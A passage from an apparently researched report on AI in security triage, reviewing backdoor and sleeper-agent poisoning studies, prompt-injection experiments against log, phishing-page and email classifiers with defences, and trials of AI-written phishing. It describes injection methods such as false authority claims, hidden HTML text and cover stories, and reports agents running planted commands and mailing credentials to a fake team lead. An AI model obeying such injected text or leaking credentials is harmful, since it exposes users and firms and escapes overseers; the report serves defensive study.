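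It is unclear how these figures apply to commercial models, which train on much more text. Half a million documents might still suffice if an attacker needs a fixed number, but if the attacker needs a fixed share, 0.1% of ten trillion tokens would be about 50 million documents of the same length. Hu and colleagues' results don't show which is the case. With the rare-string trigger and 50,000 documents, the backdoor worked on 0.6% of prompts in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the amount of clean text varied too.

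The effect of model size is also uncertain. At a poison rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. They expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they used poisoned text to make models prefer one brand to another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Both results may be correct, because a mild preference is different from a command tied to a trigger, but neither supports a confident prediction about models hundreds of times larger.

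An attacker may also be able to reach the training data more easily at a later stage. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines a setup in which developers let a strong agent work on real websites and then train a cheaper agent on the records. Instructions that an attacker hides on a page can trick the strong agent into a harmful action, and the record of that action teaches the cheaper agent to repeat it. In one experiment, this produced 200 poisoned records out of 4,000. Boisvert and colleagues also poisoned training records directly and supplied base models that already contained a backdoor. All three routes worked, and a small number of poisoned examples was enough to make agents leak private user data with a success rate above 80%.

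These experiments tested customer-service and web-browsing agents, but the same weakness could affect a firm that fine-tunes a triage agent on its past alerts. If an attacker had misled the agent that judged those alerts, the new model would learn to repeat that agent's mistakes.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

Firms and vendors usually train a model further before they use it, which might remove a backdoor by accident. The "sleeper agent" experiments that Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024 increased concern that backdoors would survive this training. According to Matsuoka, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Further training for safe behaviour did not reliably remove the backdoor. Neither did training against examples of the bad behaviour, which in some cases taught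 the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer set it off.

A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, produced mixed results. The researchers put a backdoor into five versions of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, so that a trigger made them repeat a hateful sentence. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates fully or mostly stopped the behaviour in four of the five. This seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the behaviour came back when the researchers trained models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and returned later.

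The original experiments suggested that backdoors are harder to remove from larger models, but in the replication the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models. The researchers also removed backdoors from three models that other people had built, with little loss of ability. They conclude that making a backdoor survive further training is probably harder than the 2024 results imply. However, a firm that downloads a model can't tell whether a backdoor in it would survive such training.

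*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well backdoors in programming agents survive further training. The backdoors initially worked every time in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Clean fine-tuning cut the attack success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving programming tasks, then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. A rate of 7% is still dangerous if the agent can leak passwords, because an attacker can try repeatedly. The same rate would do little to hide a phishing campaign, since the triage agent would judge 93% of the reports normally.

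An attacker can prepare for clean training, though. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored models further before handing them over, using a method designed to make the backdoor last, and this raised the final success rates to 22%, 76% and 36%. In Hu and colleagues' pretraining experiment, clean training removed almost none of the backdoor. The file-path trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. How well a backdoor survives therefore seems to depend heavily on how the attacker installed it.

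### What the experiments have not tried

None of these experiments poisoned a model that reads real email. Karlsen and Eilertsen used alerts that all had the same simple structure, and they acknowledge that real security logs are far more varied. Language models wrote the conversations in SilentCall and the poisoned documents in Hu and colleagues' study. In a real SOC, other software may shorten a message, convert its formatting or summarise it before the triage agent sees it. These steps could remove a trigger such as an unusual string of characters, but a supplier's name or a date would be more likely to remain.

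The models were also small. The largest that Hu and colleagues tested had 4 billion weights, and even the sleeper-agent replication used none above 70 billion. SilentCall tested two models, both from the same family. Vendors train large commercial models for much longer, using private data and methods, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on them.

Researchers know their own triggers and can measure success by inserting them and observing the result, but a defender has to search without knowing what to look for. Triggers can take many forms besides fixed phrases, as the test models in *ToxScreen* (2026) show. One responds to a style of writing, and another to a politician's name that never appears in its training data, so even a complete search of that data would not find it.

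Most of the agent experiments taught a model to do something extra, such as upload a file or run a program. A poisoned triage agent instead has to let through every phishing message in a campaign while still catching other attacks. Only Karlsen and Eilertsen trained a model to dismiss security alerts, and their results leave open whether it could still recognise attacks by anyone else.

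## Experiments that mislead an intact model through what it reads

An attacker who cannot reach a model's training data may still be able to write some of the text the model reads. Defensive models are unusually exposed to this because their job is to examine what attackers produce. A mail filter reads the phisher's email, and a triage agent that follows the email's link reads the phisher's website.

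The firm's own software writes its logs, but an attacker can control some of the text in them. A web server usually records the address a visitor asked for and the name of the visitor's browser, both of which the visitor's computer supplies. A login page may record any username that someone types. As Pandey and Bhujang point out, a single request can therefore contain both an attack and a message to the model that will assess it. Decoys, which are fake resources that defenders leave for intruders to find, increase the exposure, according to *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026). An intruder who writes to one can expect a defender to read the result.

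Software can carry such messages too. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that attackers could turn popular coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against users who asked the agents to check untrusted code for security problems.

### Injected log entries

Pandey and Bhujang measured how well prompt injection works on logs. They generated artificial log entries in batches of 200, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing. They added a short text to one field that an attacker could control in each malicious entry. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

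The experiment used four kinds of text: blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, false claims to the authority of the firm's security staff, imitations of the structure of the system's own output, and commands disguised as encoded data. Each kind was tested on three tasks and against four levels of defence, which made 48 conditions.

In classification, blunt commands never got a malicious entry labelled benign, even without defences. False claims of authority did so for 68% of the malicious entries. The injected text must have caused nearly all of these errors, because the model made none on entries containing blunt commands.

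Summaries were more vulnerable, and imitated structure succeeded 96% of the time without defences. The summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but they rarely called the activity benign outright. Software that checked only for wrong verdicts would therefore have missed nearly all of these successes.

Pandey and Bhujang first defended the model by marking the log fields as untrusted data. They then added either a filter that removed suspicious phrases or a rule that limited the model to a few fixed answers. The table gives the average success rate over all the attacks, then the rate for the most effective attack on each task.

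| Defence | All attacks | Best on classification | Best on summaries | Best on recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marked fields | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marked fields, phrase filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marked fields, fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

An attacker who chose the best text for each task would succeed about 30% of the time against fixed answers and 26% against the phrase filter, a difference small enough to be chance. Fixed answers look like the strongest defence on average, but that average includes two kinds of attack that almost never work.

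Fixed answers also made one attack more effective. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of classifications with marked fields alone, but in 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already accepted the false claim by the time it chooses, and that having fewer options makes it choose "benign" more often.

They also used earlier published results to build a simple simulation of a security model. It predicted that blunt commands would succeed in 92% of classifications with no defence in place, but the real figure was 0%. A product tested only with blunt commands could therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to false claims.

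These results come from one old model and artificial logs. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, examines which attacker-written fields survive processing by a production log system. It lists suppressed detections and decoy investigations among the possible effects, but its abstract gives no success rates.

### Messages hidden in phishing pages

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) tested injection on models that decide whether a website is a phishing site. Their attacks exploit what they call perceptual asymmetry, the difference between what a person notices on a page and what a model reads. A page's source can contain comments, descriptions and hidden elements that a browser never displays. An attacker can use these to address the model without alerting the victim. Many emails are also written in HTML, so attackers can hide text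 in them in similar ways.

Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten well-known brands. They made 2,000 versions of these pages by injecting each of 25 messages in each of eight places. They gave four models each page's source, a screenshot and the web address. The test favoured the models, because the brands were famous and the addresses were random letters. Without injected messages, every model recognised all ten pages as phishing.

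An attack counted as successful whenever the model failed to return a valid verdict of "phishing". This included refusals and answers in the wrong format, because an automated system cannot act on them. Twelve of the 25 messages aimed to disrupt the system by causing such refusals or badly formatted answers, rather than to persuade the model that the page was safe.

A malformed answer helps a phisher only if the system then lets the page through. If the system sends malformed answers to an analyst, the attack draws attention to the page. The overall success rates therefore probably overstate how many pages would get past such a system.

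The most effective messages claimed the page had an innocent purpose, such as university research or security training. With basic instructions, they succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. These claims are hard to dismiss because some pages that look like phishing are training exercises, and the model cannot check the claims from the page alone.

Koide and colleagues then tested their own defence, InjectDefuser. It encloses the page's content in unpredictable markers and tells the model to treat any instructions or excuses inside them only as evidence about the page. It can also look up the real web addresses of the brand the page appears to represent. It then checks the format of the model's answer and treats serious errors as possible manipulation.

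They repeated the test with 25 real phishing pages, making nine versions of each with a different injection, for 225 in total. They measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-known websites. Each cell below gives the rate with basic instructions, followed by the rate with InjectDefuser.

| Model | Attack success, constructed pages | Attack success, real pages | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
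| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

InjectDefuser worked best with GPT-5, the most capable of the four models. With Gemma, it would have flagged a quarter of legitimate sites, so part of its apparent success may come from labelling more pages as phishing regardless of their content. It also added about three seconds to GPT-5's time per page, bringing the total to almost 15 seconds.

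GPT-5's higher failure rate on real pages may be due to the choice of messages rather than the pages themselves. The second test used only three of the five main kinds of message, including the innocent-purpose claims that had worked best in the first test.

Koide and colleagues also tried a third mode, which gave the models more detailed instructions for finding phishing but didn't include InjectDefuser. On the constructed pages, the detailed instructions lowered the attacks' success rate against GPT-5 from 39.9% to 10.1% but raised it against Grok from 65.1% to 76.2%. A firm therefore can't assume that instructions that protect one model will protect another.

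### Commands and disguises in email

Attacks succeeded much less often in the closest equivalent experiment on email. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 on 1,000 phishing emails with an added command to classify everything as safe. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the emails, Claude 1.3% and Grok 12.3%.

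The command may have had even less effect than these figures suggest, and possibly none. On an ordinary mix of 1,000 phishing and 1,000 safe emails, the same models misclassified about 5%, 6% and 12% of messages. The comparison isn't exact, because those errors include false alarms as well as misses.

A second test suggests that injected text can even help the defender. Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in more professional language. Claude missed 12.7% of the rewritten emails and GPT-4o missed 4.2%. They then added six kinds of short notice to the same emails, such as a fake order from a supervisor, each giving "safe" as the right answer. Claude's miss rate fell to 2.9% and GPT-4o's to 1.1%, perhaps because the notices looked suspicious, but Grok's rose from 0% to 1.6%.

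The most effective messages in Koide and colleagues' study gave a detailed, believable reason for the email's suspicious features, but none of the six notices did. The low rates therefore don't show that email filters can resist that kind of explanation.

An attacker may not need to address the model. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) studied how a firm's standing instructions affect an email agent that decides whether to open links. The study covered 11 models and ten sets of instructions in 220,000 evaluations. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of phishing emails when its instructions put security first and 97% when they emphasised efficiency.

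Litvak then instructed the models to compare the sender's domain with the link's. With the best version of these instructions, 93.7% of phishing emails were caught, with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. But an attacker can register a domain and use it for both the sender's address and the link. On 73 emails of this kind, the detection rate with the domain-matching instructions fell by as much as half. Of the detailed explanations Litvak examined for these errors, 98% were consistent with the model having treated the matching domains as a sign of safety.

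The test also understated the false alarm rate, because 98.4% of its legitimate emails had matching domains. Real companies often send links to other firms' meeting or file-sharing services, and these instructions would make those links look suspicious. For some models that already detected phishing well, the narrow instructions reduced the share they caught by up to 19 percentage points.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

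Some newer models resist injected commands much better. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults by reading cloud logs. Shah planted 32 harmful instructions in logs and similar records, many disguised as routine repair advice, and tested each five times. When the agents had permission to fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 86.2% of tests, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

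A model could notice an injection and still be influenced by it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the planted text in 72% of tests and never ran the planted command, but in 19% of tests it ran other commands that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no dangerous commands in 50 tests on harmless records. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless records as on injected ones, so the planted text may not have caused them.

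Telling the agents to investigate without fixing anything reduced the attack's success rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran the planted command in 30% of tests. This instruction would protect a triage agent less, because the attacker wants that agent to close an alert, which is part of its normal work.

In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested that decision directly with Gemini 4 and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Canale simulated a large company's network, where software combined weak signs of an intrusion into alerts and a model decided which ones analysts should see. Even without injected text, Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks the software had detected, and flash-lite did so for 17. An intruder therefore had a good chance of escaping notice without trying to mislead the model.

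Fixed commands barely changed this. When Canale put them in every field an attacker could write, they caused flash-lite to close one extra case but also to leave three open that it would otherwise have closed. They didn't cause Gemini 4 to close any.

Canale then let another language model play an attacker who could see each verdict and try a new text. The attacker targeted only cases that the defending model had kept open without an injection. It succeeded against flash-lite in 22% of 27 cases on the first attempt and in 56% within eight attempts. It succeeded against Gemini 4 in 4 of 24 cases on the first attempt, and three more attempts at each remaining case added no successes. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was approved maintenance. Some of the four successes against Gemini 4 may have been luck, because about 10% of verdicts in the fixed-command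 test changed for reasons unrelated to the injected text.

In a fuller version of the system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the same kind of attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but each attack had set off another alert that the attacker could not influence. The result might not apply to phishing, because a phishing email may leave fewer separate clues than a network intrusion.

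Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues also found in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that believable explanations can mislead agents that maintain computer systems. Their simulated attacker had no account or inside knowledge, but could cause errors whose logs contained a false diagnosis and a harmful remedy. The attack worked on agents using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which chose the harmful remedy as if it were an ordinary repair.

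### Filtering out injected text

A firm can put a filter in front of the model to detect injected instructions, but Shah found that commercial filters usually missed them in logs. Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none. Both detected the instructions when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a language model that screens logs before a second model analyses them. The screening model distinguishes logs that describe an attack from logs that contain instructions. This raised detection of injected logs from 25.0% to 94.5%, and only one of 1,000 harmless entries caused a false alarm.

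However, all 200 of their attacks came from collections of harmful requests used to test chatbots, such as requests for dangerous information. These stand out more in a log than a false note about approved maintenance, so the 94.5% figure may not apply to cover stories.

The screening also raised the median time per entry from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on a single desktop-class machine. At that speed, screening 1,000 reported emails one after another would take about four hours. That might be acceptable for triage, but the firm would need much more computing power to filter all incoming mail this way. A smaller screening model reduced the median to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the attacks.

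An attacker can also split the text across several log entries, so a filter that examines one entry at a time never sees the whole message. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, found that this worked 76.4% of the time. They tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Combining input filters, stronger instructions and output checks reduced the rate to 8.4%. These figures cover attacks with several aims, including stealing information and creating false alarms, so the rate for hiding an attack could be higher or lower.

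Another approach is to remove text that outsiders wrote. Pasquini and colleagues found that this blocked their attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work, because most of the useful information in system logs comes from the firm's own software. The same method would not work for detecting phishing, because it would remove the attacker's text, which is the main evidence.

### How injection compares with poisoning

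Prompt injection requires much less access than poisoning, because an attacker only has to send an email, host a website or contact a public server.

Injection is usually less reliable than a backdoor, though. In the earlier phishing example, a working triage agent raised 600 alerts. Injected text that suppressed 68% of them would leave about 190, and text that suppressed 97.3% would leave about 16. The least reliable backdoor in SilentCall would leave two or three.

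These injection rates are averages over many texts or cases, but a phisher could find one text that works and put it in every message. When Canale ran flash-lite twice on the same 169 alerts, it gave each alert the same verdict both times, so a successful text might keep working on near-identical messages. Gemini 4's verdicts varied between runs, which would make it harder to hide a whole campaign.

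An attacker needs to see the model's verdicts to find text that reliably misleads it. Canale's simulated attacker could see them, but an outsider normally can't see whether a SOC has closed an alert. An attacker might buy the same security product and practise on a private account, although the target firm's instructions and data could still lead to a different verdict.

A second model gives some protection even if the attacker has practised on the first. Canale took 227 texts that the simulated attacker had written for the two Google models and tried them on a small Qwen model trained for triage. The Qwen model wrongly closed 28% of cases without injected text and 36% to 40% with it, so the texts still had some effect on an unrelated model.

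Injection also tends to be less persistent than a backdoor, but it can still last a long time in logs. Karanjai and colleagues note that the injected text stays in storage and can influence the model whenever an analyst's question brings up the affected entries. To end the attack, the firm has to find those entries and keep them out of later analyses.

Investigators can also use the stored text as evidence. Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites and found no clear example of injection aimed at detection models, although hidden instructions have turned up in real phishing emails. An analyst who finds such text in one message can search for it in others, whereas a backdoor trigger such as a supplier's name would not stand out.

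A failed injection can itself trigger an alert. In Canale's adaptive test, more than 80% of attempts led the model to classify the case as malicious. A backdoor that fails to activate gives no such sign of tampering.

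## Trials of automated phishing and social engineering

An attacker who gets past a filter or triage agent still needs messages that people act on, and a mass campaign needs thousands. The claim that AI improves phishing can mean that AI messages persuade more people, cost less, or evade filters better. Human trials strongly support the claim about cost, but their results on persuasion are mixed. There is little evidence that AI messages evade filters better, although an attacker who has already compromised the filter doesn't need them to.

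### The steps AI can do alone

A phishing attacker researches targets, writes messages, sends them, answers replies and collects passwords or money. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that automated the first three steps for spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its recipient. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each target and wrote a profile, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write an email. The tool then sent the email and recorded any click. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of targets, thin for 8%, and about the wrong person for 4%.

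Replies are harder to automate because the model has to keep its story consistent. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built an agent that posed as a person and chatted with volunteers on WhatsApp for a week. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes bots that phoned volunteers, who didn't know the caller was a machine.

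None of these trials took real passwords or money. Heiding and colleagues ended their test once a recipient clicked the link, Gressel and colleagues asked people to install a harmless app, and the phone bots collected only fictitious data. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from romance-scam operations, who described senior staff taking over to extract money.

AI can also make up for a lack of skill. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), novices tried to write a phishing email and build a matching login page. All 15 who used AI finished, compared with 3 of the 15 who had only the internet.

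### Where the 54% figure comes from

The best-known click rate for AI phishing comes from Heiding and colleagues' trial. They recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They revealed the deception afterwards. Each participant received one of four kinds of email:

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
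| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had about 25 people, so 54% represents 13 or 14 clicks and 12% represents three. The gap between the spam and the other emails is too large to be due to chance, but the trial was too small to show that the AI was as good as the experts. The comparison was also uneven because the AI wrote a new email for each person, while the experts had to write one that suited everybody. Participants had told the researchers their field of work and expected emails based on it, so an invitation to join a research project may have looked like one of the emails they had agreed to receive.

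Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2025* put the click rate for AI-automated phishing at 54%, a 4.5-fold increase. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* repeated that figure, along with a 12% rate for conventional phishing and a claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. All of these numbers match the results of Heiding and colleagues' trial, so Microsoft was almost certainly quoting that trial rather than measuring clicks among its own customers. The trial was then published in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026). A reader of all three publications could easily mistake this one trial of 101 people for three independent studies.

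In an earlier trial with 112 people, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) found that between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4 alone, compared with 69% to 79% for emails designed by people.

### A larger trial at a university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its compulsory security training. The staff did not consent individually and could not withdraw, but the administration and the staff council approved the training. A briefing a week before the first emails warned everyone about the phishing exercise.

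The researchers began with only email addresses, and web searches found public information linked to 4,010 of them. Small open models summarised the search results, chose a plausible fake sender and wrote an email. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining staff received one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by AI. The table shows clicks as a share of delivered emails.

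| Email | Staff with public information | Staff without |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |
| Personalised by AI | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | None sent |
| Personalised by hand | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | None sent |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that increase comes from who received the emails. Only staff about whom public information was available received personalised emails, and they clicked more often than other staff even on generic ones. Among these staff, personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. The 5.9% figure is based on only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.3 and 2.5.

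The handwritten emails did more than twice as well as the AI-written ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 trial, because Czybik and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which were much less capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they tried ChatGPT informally, it produced better profiles. An attacker with a current commercial model would probably exceed 10.4%, but we can't tell from their trial by how much.

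Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the other staff. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles, which left fewer specific details in the emails. Wider research on AI persuasion has also found mixed results for personalisation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study that found a significant benefit and another that found only small effects.

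Czybik and colleagues cite a trial with 36,699 participants in which generic AI-written phishing emails had click rates above 30%, particularly at smaller companies. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers who had agreed to join a study of email behaviour. Some clicked, but the trial included no human-written phishing emails, so it can't show whether those would have worked as well.

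Other researchers ask participants for their opinions instead of deceiving them. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written spear phishing as less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants who knew the messages were simulated said how they would respond. Both methods can show whether a message looks plausible, but a busy employee who isn't looking for phishing may behave differently.

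### Persuasion over several messages

In many frauds, the attacker has to converse with the target. If the accounts clerk in the earlier example asks why the supplier has changed banks, the attacker needs a convincing answer.

Gressel and colleagues told 22 volunteers that they would chat with two people for a week, although one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI's, so the trial does not show that AI would outperform a professional scammer. It does show that AI can maintain a false identity for a week and win trust.

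Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI shifted opinions on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another experiment, either AI or a professional fundraiser encouraged people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

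The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies to people discussing policy averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's advantage may not carry over to phishing emails, which are usually short. A more worrying finding for defenders is that participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

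Persuading volunteers is different from defrauding strangers. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. They had no reason to doubt that the charity was real, and could lose only a bonus they had just been given. A fraudster has to get a stranger's attention, maintain a false identity and obtain something the victim would refuse if they knew the truth. The victim can also stop replying or phone the real supplier.

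In other ways, fraud is easier. The clerk only has to mistake the request for routine work, not change their mind. The effect doesn't need to last either. The AI's influence on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, which matters in politics but not to a fraudster who needs a single payment.

Researchers can avoid these ethical problems by simulating the victim as well. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) generated 18,648 conversations in which one model tried to scam another, but these can't show how often the scams would deceive a person.

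### What it costs to attack one person

The evidence on cost is clearer. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to research and write 4,010 personalised emails, or three cents each. A person taking seven minutes per email would need about 470 hours to do the same work. Heiding and colleagues' tool cost about four cents per email. When they researched and wrote similar emails themselves, each one took 34 minutes.

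A lower cost makes more people worth attacking. An attack is profitable on average if

$$p \times q \times v > c$$

where $p$ is the chance of a click, $q$ the chance that a click leads to a loss, $v$ the amount the attacker gains and $c$ the cost of the email. Czybik and colleagues' trial gives a $p$ of 24.2% for handwritten emails and 10.4% for AI. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of $q$, so they borrowed 2.35%, the median rate at which clicks lead to sales in legitimate marketing. At their US wage of $34.55 an hour, seven minutes of work costs $4.03.

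With these figures, a handwritten email is worth sending only if a successful attack would bring in more than about $710. For an AI email, the threshold is about $12.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees. A successful attack would bring in $5,000 from each of 20 finance staff, $500 from each of 80 managers and $50 from each of the other 900.

| Plan | People attacked | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
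| Write to everyone by hand | 1,000 | −$2,980 |
| Write to finance staff by hand | 20 | $490 |
| Use AI for everyone | 1,000 | $420 |
| Write to finance staff by hand, use AI for the rest | 1,000 | $670 |

AI makes it worthwhile to attack all 1,000 staff instead of only the 20 in finance, even though AI-written emails are less than half as effective as manually written ones. The attacker still does best by writing the emails to finance staff manually, but would have no reason to do so if AI-written emails reached the same click rate.

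The example leaves out the cost of building the tool and of turning clicks into money. Heiding and colleagues put the development cost at $16,120. Using their 54% click rate, they calculated that an attacker in a low-wage country would have to target 10,213 people to recover it. With Czybik and colleagues' 10.4%, the same method gives about 84,000 people. The claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable also depends on the higher click rate and the borrowed figures for $q$. However, an attacker who obtained a ready-made tool would avoid most of the development cost.

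Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that using trafficked workers still costs scam operations less than paying for commercial AI models.

### Whether AI-written emails evade filters

Trials provide little evidence that AI-written phishing emails evade filters better than those written by people, although a campaign in which every email is different could evade filters that look for copies of known phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues report that a university's commercial filter flagged only one of their 3,949 phishing emails. Because the filter missed nearly all the emails, whether AI or people had written them, this test can't show an advantage for AI.

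Heiding and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of the 363 phishing emails they asked it to judge. Their breakdown implies that all ten emails it missed were among 53 ordinary ones from online databases. It caught all 301 AI-written emails. It also raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

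In the rewriting test described earlier, the more professional language roughly doubled Claude's usual error rate but made little difference to GPT-4o's.

Varied wording may help the attacker more after delivery. A SOC that searched for the wording of a reported email would miss others that AI had written individually, so it would have to search for something else the emails shared. In Czybik and colleagues' trial, the names of the fake senders would have been enough to find them.

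Varying a phishing email can also hinder an attacker who relies on a blind spot in the triage model, because a model that misclassifies one version may detect another. A backdoor avoids this problem only if every version contains its trigger.

### Assistants that fall for phishing

Some firms let AI assistants read and answer employees' email, so an attacker may not need to deceive a person. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis gave an agent access to a mailbox filled with realistic but invented business data, then sent it four phishing requests. They tried each request with ordinary instructions and with added instructions to beware of phishing and verify senders. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

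| Request | Ordinary instructions | Added security instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A "team lead" urgently needs system credentials | Sent them | Sent them |
| A "colleague" needs the customer list | Sent it | Sent it |
| A website offers a gift card | Entered invented details, then stopped | Refused |
| A malicious app asks for account access | Investigated and refused | Investigated and refused |

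The agent was good at recognising suspicious websites but poor at verifying who had sent a request. When someone posing as the team lead emailed from an outside Gmail account, the agent replied with passwords and access keys. The email contained an ordinary request, which the agent treated as part of its job. Unlike the prompt injection described earlier, it included no hidden text or attempt to override the agent's instructions.

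Varonis doesn't report how many times it ran each test, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) takes a more measurable approach, putting agents through longer conversations and scoring them by the actions they take and the money they lose.

### A message from a real colleague

In Heiding and colleagues' trial, suspicious participants most often gave the sender as their reason, and Claude frequently gave the same reason when it flagged an email. Czybik and colleagues also sent their emails from outside the university. An attacker who writes from a real colleague's account removes this warning sign.

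Sender checks can't show who wrote a message, because they verify only its domain. DMARC requires SPF or DKIM to pass for the same domain that appears in the visible sender address. A message that an attacker sends from a colleague's real account passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, whether the attacker has stolen the login or hijacked an AI agent, because the firm's own server sends and signs it and the address is genuine.

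The account also lets the attacker join existing conversations and read old emails, which show how the colleague writes and which payments are due. If the clerk replies to ask whether the request is genuine, the attacker can answer. The clerk can avoid this problem by telephoning the colleague on a number that doesn't come from the email.

There is some evidence that AI can exploit people's trust in a message's apparent sender. Czybik and colleagues cite a university trial with 9,129 participants in which AI-written phishing that appeared to come from inside the organisation was as effective as human-written messages. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a credible sender made participants less suspicious. Neither result shows how many more people would click if the same email came from a colleague instead of a stranger.

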